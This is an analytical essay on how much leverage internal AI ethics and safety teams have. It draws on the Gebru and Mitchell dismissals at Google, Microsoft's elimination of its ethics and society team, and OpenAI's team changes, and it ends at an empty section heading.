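# What the firing and disbanding of AI ethics and safety teams shows about the power of internal advocates

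## What do AI ethics and safety teams do, and what would it mean for them to have leverage?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to work out what harm a system could do and to press their colleagues to prevent it. One may test whether a hiring program rates women lower than men with the same record, and another may test whether a chatbot could help somebody make a dangerous virus. These people are internal advocates, as are employees who choose to press ethical or safety concerns inside the company even though it isn't their job.

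Since 2020 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have fired internal advocates or broken up their teams. Each case may show that people who argue for caution inside a company have no power, but judging that requires knowing what the teams were for and what having power would have looked like.

### Ethics teams and safety teams

An ethics team, which many companies now call a responsible-AI team, deals mostly with harm to the people who use a company's products or are judged by them: unfair treatment, lost privacy, and decisions that nobody can explain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. The tasks that came up most often were fairness testing (checking whether a system's results differ systematically between social groups), designing models whose outputs people can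 interpret, and documenting how a system was built and tested. Before about 2023, these tasks were mostly done by individual enthusiasts who improvised. Later studies describe specialised jobs and set procedures. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than building and shipping AI. Most of the studies rely on interviews, so they record how the people doing the work see it.

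An alignment team researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It studies the model itself, sometimes a model more capable than any that exists yet. A company may also have a team that tests models for severe risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such team, OpenAI's preparedness team, which worked out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

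Ethics and safety overlap, and Deng and colleagues count safety among the topics of responsible AI, but the teams need different things from their employer. An ethics team usually needs a product team to change or delay a product, and it can lose by having the product launch over its objection. An alignment team needs access to the company's best models and a share of its compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. It competes for both with the researchers who build the next model, and if it loses, it can be left unable to run an experiment.

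### Where a team sits

A team's standing depends largely on its place in the company, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Four positions are common, and a team can hold more than one.

A research group studies problems and publishes what it finds. Google's Ethical AI team and OpenAI's superalignment team were mainly research groups. Such a group has some freedom to choose its questions, but its findings affect a product only if someone else acts on them.

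An advisory hub writes guidance, trains colleagues and answers their questions. Two bodies at Microsoft did parts of this work. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* explains that an Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and the ethics and society team showed designers how to apply them. But people can ignore advice. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team patiently coached developers and gave them clear templates for assessing risks. Developers mostly didn't use the templates, and one said she would do so only if the company made her. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. This is only one organisation, but its hub seems to have done most things right.

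Other specialists work inside product teams. They hear about a design early, when it is easier to change, but they share the product team's deadlines and often its manager. Moving ethics or safety work from a separate team into research or product teams is called integration. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, described the company's 2022 reorganisation this way, telling staff that the "central hub" was handing over its responsibilities.

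The remaining position is that of a reviewer with gatekeeping authority, a formal right to delay or block a publication, product or model release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) sharply distinguish this right from the ability to warn, audit or recommend. They compare it to a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They also want evidence that somebody has used the right to stop, or tested it in front of independent observers. Such evidence is useful because Deng and colleagues find that companies increasingly set up steering committees and require products to meet risk thresholds before deployment. A committee on an organisation chart is much weaker evidence of gatekeeping than a product launch that the committee delayed.

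### What leverage is and where it comes from

A person or team has leverage if they can get a company to do something its leaders would not otherwise have done. This is hard to judge because it requires knowing what the leaders would have done otherwise. If a safety team recommends a delay that leaders had already chosen because the servers were not ready, the team gets what it wanted without exercising leverage. But if a product manager drops a risky feature because she expects the reviewers to object, the reviewers have leverage even though nobody outside sees a conflict. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that counting decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than counting stops.

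Ethics staff seem to start with little leverage. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who work, or recently worked, on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees had no authority over products, and they made progress by presenting concerns as matters of legal compliance or product quality. These arguments do change products, so they count as leverage, but they help little when a practice is legal and doesn't make the product worse.

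For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI. They had approached more than 150, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may leave out people with better or worse experiences. The interviewees described what they lacked, which is a fair guide to where leverage comes from.

The most obvious source of leverage is formal authority. If no model can ship without a reviewer's signature, the reviewer can stop a launch without persuading anyone. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted the authority to require changes before a launch, but they did not have it.

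Control of resources can also give a team some leverage. Product managers in the study controlled the schedule and the budget, so an ethics worker who wanted a flawed dataset relabelled might have to ask the product team to pay for it. An ethics team with its own budget could order the relabelling itself. For an alignment team, the equivalent is compute that no other group can claim.

Another source of leverage is a sponsor, a senior person who wins resources and attention for a team. Gupta (2022), in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, writes that leaders give an ethics team resources and "air-cover", meaning room to experiment. For example, a vice president might tell a colleague that a launch must wait for the ethics team's test. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when that meant getting in the way of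 a launch. Sponsorship is also easy to lose. One intern in the study had three bosses in three months, and a new boss isn't bound by the old one's promises. Authority written into a release procedure should last longer, although the procedure can also be changed.

Employees have leverage when their skills are hard to replace and they can credibly threaten to leave. A company can ignore a threat to quit from someone it could replace in a month, and it can take for granted an expert who has no other job to go to. An alignment researcher whom two rival laboratories would hire immediately meets both conditions. Policy and design specialists probably have less leverage. Deng and colleagues report that these specialists' jobs are often insecure, while companies steer engineers towards building models.

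The last source of leverage is an outside audience whose reaction the company's leaders care about, such as regulators, customers, courts or the press. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's outputs gained support inside the company once customers visibly asked for it. Advocates also point to European privacy law, which their legal departments already take seriously. But an outside audience can also weaken the advocates' position. Platformer observes that a team that writes down risks may create legal trouble for the company if the documents are revealed in a lawsuit.

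### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can withdraw (exit), or they can try to improve it by complaining, arguing and proposing changes (voice). Exit shows the organisation that something is wrong, but people who use voice can also explain what the problem is.

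When leaving is easy, people have less reason to stay and argue. Hirschman's example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children first, so the school loses the people who could have said what had gone wrong. The same could happen to a safety team if its most worried members resign and the rest are less inclined to object. But a complaint also carries more weight when the person making it could leave, which is why a credible threat to leave is among the sources of leverage above.

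Inside a company, managers have authority over the people who complain and may take criticism for disloyalty, so a loyal employee may say nothing. Any harm from speaking up falls on one person, while everyone shares any benefit, so employees have a reason to act together or not at all. Sam, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because the company's process had no place for such an objection.

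Hirschman (2008) pointed out in *Exit and voice* that people can use both responses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did so in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that he resigned and publicly accused AI laboratories of racing towards systems that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, used voice alone. He stayed and said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

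### How a job or a team can end

Journalists often write that a company is "getting rid of" its ethics or safety staff. That phrase can refer to five different events, which are evidence of different things.

A dismissal is the firing of a named person. It shows that somebody with authority wanted that person gone, but the reason is usually disputed. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. People can also disagree about whether to call it a firing. Platformer writes that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation, and Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google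 Research, write of her "departure".

A layoff cuts jobs rather than singling out people, so it is better evidence of a company's budget and priorities than of anyone's conduct. Microsoft's ethics and society team lost its last members during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. A transfer keeps employees and their skills in the company but changes their manager, their tasks and perhaps their freedom to object.

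Dissolution is the end of a team as a unit, whether its members lose their jobs or move elsewhere. Constantin's article relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, apparently without job losses, and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists, but neither disputes who now has the work.

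A resignation is the employee's own decision, so it is mainly evidence of what that employee expected. Dave, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started the AI ethics work at his former company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower there without protection. His departure was not reported in the news, and quiet exits like his are one reason publicly known cases may not be representative.

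### Five questions, and the main episodes

Labels alone will not settle how much leverage a team had. Five questions get closer to it.

1. What did the team ask for? Without a request, whether for a delay, a change to a product or a share of compute, there is nothing to measure its influence against.
2. What did it get? A promise counts for less than delivery, and a company may grant part of a request.
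3. Who decided? The manager who announces a decision may be passing on pressure from above. Montgomery told Microsoft's team that the pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer was very high.
4. What reason did the company give? The stated reason may be true, false or incomplete, and it fixes what other evidence would confirm or undermine it.
5. Who did the work afterwards? Tasks can survive a team, though something may go missing between the new owners. After the change to preparedness at OpenAI, in Constantin's judgement, "no single team now holds the whole picture".

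The table lists the main episodes. The date given for the 2026 dismissals is that of a press report, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), which appeared a week before OpenAI's public statement of 9 October.

| Date | Company and team | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google, Ethical AI | Dismissal of Timnit Gebru, which Google called a resignation |
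| February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Dismissal of Margaret Mitchell |
| October 2022 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Transfer of most members |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Layoff of the remaining members and dissolution |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, superalignment | Resignation of both leaders and dissolution |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, preparedness | Reported dissolution, which OpenAI denies |
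| By 2 October 2026 | OpenAI, safety researchers | Dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni |

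## What did the firings at Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021 show?

Google's Ethical AI team had about 12 people and was part of Google Research. Margaret Mitchell started it, and from 2018 she led it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-written a study showing that facial recognition identified women less accurately than men. According to VentureBeat, the team published methods for companies to audit their own algorithms and work on model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

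The team worked mainly by publishing papers, so anyone who controlled its publications controlled most of its output. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager. His superiors were Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google Research. In November 2020 Kacholia told Gebru to retract a paper, and within two weeks Gebru no longer worked at Google.

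### What the paper argued

The paper was about large language models, programs that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. Google already used one of them, BERT, in its search engine. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether the people building ever larger models had thought enough about the risks.

One risk is environmental. The paper cites an estimate that a single training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people harmed by climate change are often not the people who benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building models of similar size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

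Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do, so a larger training dataset isn't necessarily a fairer one. And if a dataset is too large to document, people whom the model harms will struggle to find out why. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers can document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that models were getting high scores on tests of language understanding by manipulating the form of language without access to its meaning. It raises the concern that the race for higher scores was therefore taking researchers' time away from approaches that might achieve more.

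The last risk is that fluent text misleads people. Readers assume that whoever wrote a sentence meant something by it. The paper describes a language model as a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Extremists could use such text to fill a recruitment forum, and readers may not notice when a fluent translation is wrong. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

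"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that researchers weigh the costs before building a model, spend more on choosing and documenting data, and look for alternatives to ever larger models. It did not recommend that Google withdraw a product, but its recommendations were still awkward for a company whose researchers were building such models.

### How Google reviewed papers

Google staff had to submit papers for internal review before publishing them. The review seems to have been fairly light. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, who wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

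*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes a further check that began in June 2020, according to three employees. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up any of dozens of subjects, including face analysis, race, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

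Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos for YouTube users. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said these systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors had removed every reference to Google products. Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text. Its authors cut a passage about the legal risks after company reviews, a process one employee called a "long-haul".

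Each of these papers was changed before it was published. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Google had watered down research results before, and that she expected it to try the same with her paper. Her managers instead wanted the paper withdrawn. Reuters could not determine whether it had gone through the sensitive-topics procedure.

### The two weeks before Gebru left

Gebru has given the most detailed available account of the order to retract. On 19 November 2020, a meeting appeared in her calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. At the meeting, Kacholia told her that she must retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. She eventually learned that her manager could read her a confidential document of criticisms, but that she could not know who had contributed to it.

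Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response and sent it the next day, hoping for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names.

Gebru then set conditions for staying at Google. On Tuesday 1 December she also wrote to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies, under the subject line "Silencing Marginalized Voices in Every Way Possible", as Gadgets 360 reports. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the whole message. Most of it is about diversity, and Gebru advised colleagues to stop writing documents on the subject "because it doesn't make a difference", since leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She cited the order to retract her paper as an example of silencing, and she suggested thinking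 about how people could pressure Google from outside.

Kacholia answered the next day. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she accepted Gebru's resignation and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She explained that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru heard the news from the people who reported to her, after Google had cut off her email account.

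### Did Gebru resign?

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff on 3 December, and Gebru gave hers in the message to the mailing list, on Twitter and in interviews.

| | Dean's account | Gebru's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time for review | The authors shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks | She told public relations and policy staff before writing it, and in two months they only asked for updates |
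| Reason for the order | The paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on efficiency and on reducing bias | Nobody would say who had objected or discuss what she could change |
| Her conditions | Google must name everyone whom Dean and Kacholia had consulted and reveal the exact feedback, or she would leave and work on an end date | She had asked for "simple conditions" and would respond after her holiday |
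| The ending | Google accepted her decision to resign | She had not resigned, and Google fired her |

Her remarks about the conditions come from tweets quoted by Information Age.

The two accounts of how Gebru left Google conflict less than the words "resignation" and "dismissal" suggest. Gebru threatened to resign if Google refused her conditions, and she wanted to discuss a leaving date later. Google refused, then chose an earlier date because of what she had written to colleagues. Platformer published that message and Dean's email, but not the email in which Gebru set her conditions, so it is hard to check how definite her threat was. Even by Google's account, though, she had offered to leave later and Google ended her employment at once, so "dismissal" seems a fair word.

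It is harder to judge why her managers rejected the paper. The draft that MIT Technology Review read had 128 references. It mentioned some research on more efficient models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work had not gone far enough. Dean may still have been right that it left out important studies, but references are easy to add, and Gebru had asked what to add. Lateness doesn't explain their decision very well either. Dean himself said that somebody had approved the paper for submission, and the conference's reviewers still had to assess it. Gebru's team replied that Google applied the two-week rule "unevenly and discriminatorily", according to Misbar's *Google's Prominent AI Researcher Resigned* (2020). Kacholia and Dean probably objected to the paper's argument as well as its references and timing, though none of the published emails proves it.

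Gebru didn't think the paper was the only cause. She had spent two years fighting over how Google hired and treated women and Black employees, and she wrote that she and a colleague had once hired lawyers who threatened to sue the company. The message Kacholia cited was mainly about diversity. Google may have wanted to get rid of Gebru as much for criticizing its treatment of staff as for criticizing its models, so the case is less clear evidence about AI ethics work.

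### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell stayed on as the team's leader and criticised Google publicly. In January 2021 the company locked her out of its network. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) quotes Google's explanation that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021).

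Google fired her on 19 February. It told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reports that Google also said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. A research director and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a hastily arranged meeting and, according to one person familiar with it, explained little.

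Mitchell first responded to her firing by writing "I'm fired" on Twitter and telling VentureBeat that she was "confused and hurting". Two weeks earlier, she had published an email she had sent to Google's press office on the day she lost access. In the post introducing it, which Black Enterprise reproduces, she said she was concerned about Gebru's firing and its relationship to sexism and discrimination.

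Google's explanation and the source's explanation can both be true. An employee who gathers evidence of discrimination from company email may well break security rules, and a company may enforce those rules more strictly against a critic. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know what the files contained, who received them and how Google treated other employees who moved files in the same way. Google's statements included none of this information. The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI present the same problem.

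### The response inside and outside Google

A petition in support of Gebru grew quickly. MIT Technology Review reported more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters in the first days, and over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others by 15 December. In January, Kahn reported a similar number of employees, 2,700, but a total of only about 6,000, which conflicts with the earlier figures.

On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent its own demands to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) lists them. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, remove Kacholia from the team's reporting line, commit publicly to academic integrity and train managers in racial literacy. It also wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru. In the letter, the team argued that ethics research must be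 free to contest the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

Members of Congress who had written bills to regulate algorithms also sent questions. *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, from the Google workers' newsletter alphabetworkers, describes an inquiry by several representatives and senators. Google also lost a partner over a separate case. April Curley, who had recruited for Google at historically Black colleges, wrote that the company had fired her for raising concerns about its record on race and gender. HBCU20x20, which connects students at those colleges with employers, then cancelled an agreement to work with Google.

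Few people are known to have resigned. At least two engineers left in protest over Gebru's departure, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. The most senior person to leave was Bengio, who had been at Google for about 14 years and announced his resignation on 6 April 2021. He wrote in his email that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities", which doesn't show that he was protesting, but he had publicly supported Gebru. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that she and Mitchell had considered him an ally.

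### What Google changed

Pichai wrote to staff on 9 December 2020. He apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and he promised a review of how the company had handled it, according to KVNF (2020). He did not say that the decision had been wrong.

Dean announced the outcome of Google's inquiry on 19 February, a few hours before the news of Mitchell's dismissal. Google did not publish the findings but announced four changes. It would tie the pay of vice presidents partly to diversity goals, simplify its process for approving papers, hire more staff to work on keeping employees, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Human resources staff would review such departures, according to KTVZ. Dean wrote that Google should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and apologised.

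The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* quotes Gebru's complaint that Google now planned to do some of what it had presumably fired her for requesting, without holding anyone accountable. Her complaint is partly right. Linking vice presidents' pay to diversity goals is a form of the accountability she had requested on diversity. But she had also asked who could block a paper and on what grounds, and Google promised much less on this.

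Google did promise a clearer process. Managers told staff that it would change its review of research before July 2021, and that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, according to a recording of the meeting described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). A questionnaire can help a researcher find out earlier that her paper will run into trouble, which might have spared Gebru a retraction order one week before a deadline, but it doesn't give her a way to appeal.

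It isn't clear how far Google carried out even this. A year later, Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had worked on the team, called the review process "arbitrary" and said a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. It also reported that Google declined to say whether it had changed anything. Hanna had left by then to join a research institute that Gebru had founded, so she was hardly neutral, but Google could have answered her by describing the new rules.

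### What happened to the paper and the team

The paper came out in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability. It lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation is "The Aether". According to a note at the end, the paper had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer required it. Bender later named all seven in slides for a talk called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021). The three missing from the list were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who are thanked in the published paper for their comments. Google could make its employees remove their names, but it could not withdraw the paper, because two of the authors worked at the University of Washington and Google could not order them to retract anything. By then the dispute had given the paper far more publicity than a conference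 paper usually gets.

The day before Mitchell lost her job, Google put ten research teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president who had done pioneering work on internet voice calls but had no background in AI ethics. Several members of the team learned of this from the press. Croak reported directly to Dean, so the change seems to have met one of the team's demands, that Kacholia be removed from its management chain. But it also meant that Bengio no longer managed the team.

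In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people. A year later, Emerging Tech Brew asked Google how many people it had hired, and Google gave no figures. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams were still growing and that Google was investing more in them.

In the same article, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the enlarged group whom Google had just put on paid leave, said product divisions were not required to ask the group for ethics reviews. YouTube and the safe-search team did ask, he said, because they hear from customers when something goes wrong, but most others had to be persuaded that ethics would improve the product. If that failed, the product went ahead. Still, he thought Google was heading in the right direction. Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, said it was building tools to produce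 model cards more automatically. So one of the Ethical AI team's ideas was spreading through the company after both of the team's leaders had gone.

A separate Google team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed projects to check that products followed the company's AI principles. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded the team in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In January 2024 it emerged that Google had split the team up. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai had left her post and that 90% of the staff had moved to the trust and safety team, in the company's global affairs division. Employees doubted whether Google would keep its commitments, but the transfer alone doesn't show that the reviews got weaker. Showing that would require knowing how many projects the reviewers changed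 before and after the move.

Little information about this work at Google has become public since then, and it is unclear which part of the company does it in 2026 or whether anyone doing it can delay a launch.

### Which sources of leverage failed

The team had no formal authority that mattered in this dispute. Kacholia and Dean had the authority to block papers, and they used it on the team. The team also did not control its own resources. Leaders had let it grow to 12 people and hire two social scientists, which Gebru took as a sign that Dean was beginning to support her, but the same leaders could stop supporting its growth at any time. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left the team with Hanna, thought no amount of extra money would change this, because "if they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could".

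The team had a real sponsor in Bengio, but he was too junior. Gebru believed that his protection was the only reason Google had not pushed her out sooner, and that he got into trouble for it. A sponsor can shield a team from people at his own level or below, but Bengio could not overrule a vice president and the head of research, who eventually bypassed him.

Gebru's threat to leave failed even though she would have been very hard to replace. She was among the best-known researchers in her field, and Google had promoted her work as proof of its commitment to ethics. A threat to leave works only if the people who hear it want the employee to stay. After two years of conflict, some of Google's leaders evidently did not, and her conditions let them end the matter in a day. The threat might have worked better if a group had made it together. Thousands of colleagues signed the petition, but signing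 it didn't commit them to leave.

The team did have some influence within Google. Gebru said that other groups inundated it with requests and that senior people in Google's cloud business respected its judgement and tried to involve it in many things. Its advice may have changed some of their products without this being reported. But this influence depended on people wanting the team's help, and it was no use against vice presidents who wanted a paper withdrawn.

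Only outside pressure clearly influenced Google's leaders, and only after the decision. The petition, the press coverage and the questions from Congress probably explain most of the apologies and new procedures. Dean had said in December that Google was already working on its paper reviews, so some of the changes might have come anyway. None of the changes brought Gebru back or gave researchers the right to publish over a manager's objection.

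## What did Microsoft lose when it cut its ethics and society team in 2023?

Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other jobs and later laid off the rest. The team had not been in a public fight, as Google's Ethical AI team had when it lost one over a paper, and nobody had accused its members of breaking a rule. Its case is therefore better evidence than Google's of how much a company valued the work, though Microsoft was cutting thousands of other jobs at the time.

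### What the team did

Microsoft has six principles for AI, including fairness, transparency and accountability. Its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, turns them into rules for the whole company. But a designer who agrees that an image generator should be fair may still not know whether it should imitate a living painter. The ethics and society team helped designers with such questions. A former member told Platformer that its job was also "to create rules in areas where there were none".

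One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined and discussed the harm a product might do while they were still developing it. The team published the game as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". A game like this can reveal a problem early, but the designers decide what to do about it. Team members said they generally tried to support product development, and nothing in Platformer's account suggests they could block a launch.

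By 2022 the team was studying what could go wrong as Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products.

### From about 30 people to none

The team peaked at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, the vice president responsible, explained the change. He told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation.

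One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effects on society and that the negative ones were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he answered, explaining that the pressures had not changed and that the employee did not have his view of the situation. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work happening inside product teams.

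The recording is unusually good evidence because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected, not to the press. In it, he connected the cut to the speed of product launches, but the recording doesn't show that Nadella or Scott asked him to shrink this team. They may have demanded speed and left him to decide where to find the staff.

The remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 they joined a video call for a "business critical update" and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Montgomery may still have meant what he said in October. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, the company did not announce its 10,000 job cuts until January.

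By then Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. One employee told Platformer that cutting the team had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

### The Bing Image Creator memo

The best test of the team's influence is a memo it wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers often make their case in business terms, and this team did the same.

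The team also wrote in the memo that giving users full ownership of the images they made, as OpenAI had begun to do, was ethically suspect if an image replicated somebody's work. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their pictures. The team had foreseen a real dispute. A few months later, in February 2023, the photo agency Getty Images sued another company, Stability AI, for using more than 12 million of its images without permission.

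It proposed several remedies, and Platformer describes two. Microsoft could stop users from entering the names of living artists, or build a marketplace that offered an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees say Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible AI team.

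Both statements can be true. Microsoft could have changed the filters or the wording that users saw without adopting either proposal. In that case the memo had some influence, but the team didn't get what it most clearly asked for. Microsoft's refusal to build a marketplace is easy to understand, since that would have been a new business. Its refusal to block names is more revealing, because blocking words is technically simple. Microsoft still had reasons to hesitate, since many artists share a name with somebody else and the block would have made the product less appealing.

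A dated list of the changes Microsoft made between the memo and the launch would settle most of the disagreement, as would the tool's list of blocked words on launch day or pictures early users made using living artists' names in their prompts. To show that the team had leverage, though, Microsoft would also need records of who requested each change and whether engineers had planned it before they read the memo.

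### Microsoft's defence

Natasha Crampton, who runs Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave the company's fullest answer in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. She said that closing the team had affected seven people. She added that Microsoft had moved other members into user research and design teams, where they could apply their expertise directly, and had invested in the team behind the service that sells access to OpenAI's models.

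Crampton credited the ethics and society team's early work but argued that no single team could make a whole company follow its principles. Microsoft had learned this from privacy, security and accessibility, where it spreads responsibility across the business. Each main business group had senior leaders in charge of responsible AI, and a network of "champions" helped colleagues with it. A spokesperson also told Meyer that the company had expanded the Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses of AI (*Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, 2023).

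These figures are good evidence that Microsoft did not give up on AI ethics. Seven people are 2% of 350, and the staff also grew. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) puts it at over 400, more than half of them full time, so the full-time staff rose from 129 to at least 200 in about a year. The additions included reassigned employees as well as new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

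But headcount is a poor measure of influence. The 350 included people in sales and policy, and people who do ethics work alongside another job may have little time to object to a launch. The figure of seven also understates the loss, because the team had shrunk from about 30 before the layoff. Its former members still worked at Microsoft, but no longer as a group that could choose a problem and write a memo about it.

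Crampton also pointed to a Responsible AI Council, set up with Nadella's support, as proof that leaders were committed. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott chaired it. Scott could tell a product team to wait, which the ethics and society team could not. But he was also one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited, so some decisions would have required him to delay work he wanted done quickly.

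Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer that she had seen ethical principles embedded across Microsoft when she visited several years earlier. She thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra central team. That was a prediction, and one company's experience can't show whether integration weakens safety work in general.

### Shane Jones's warnings

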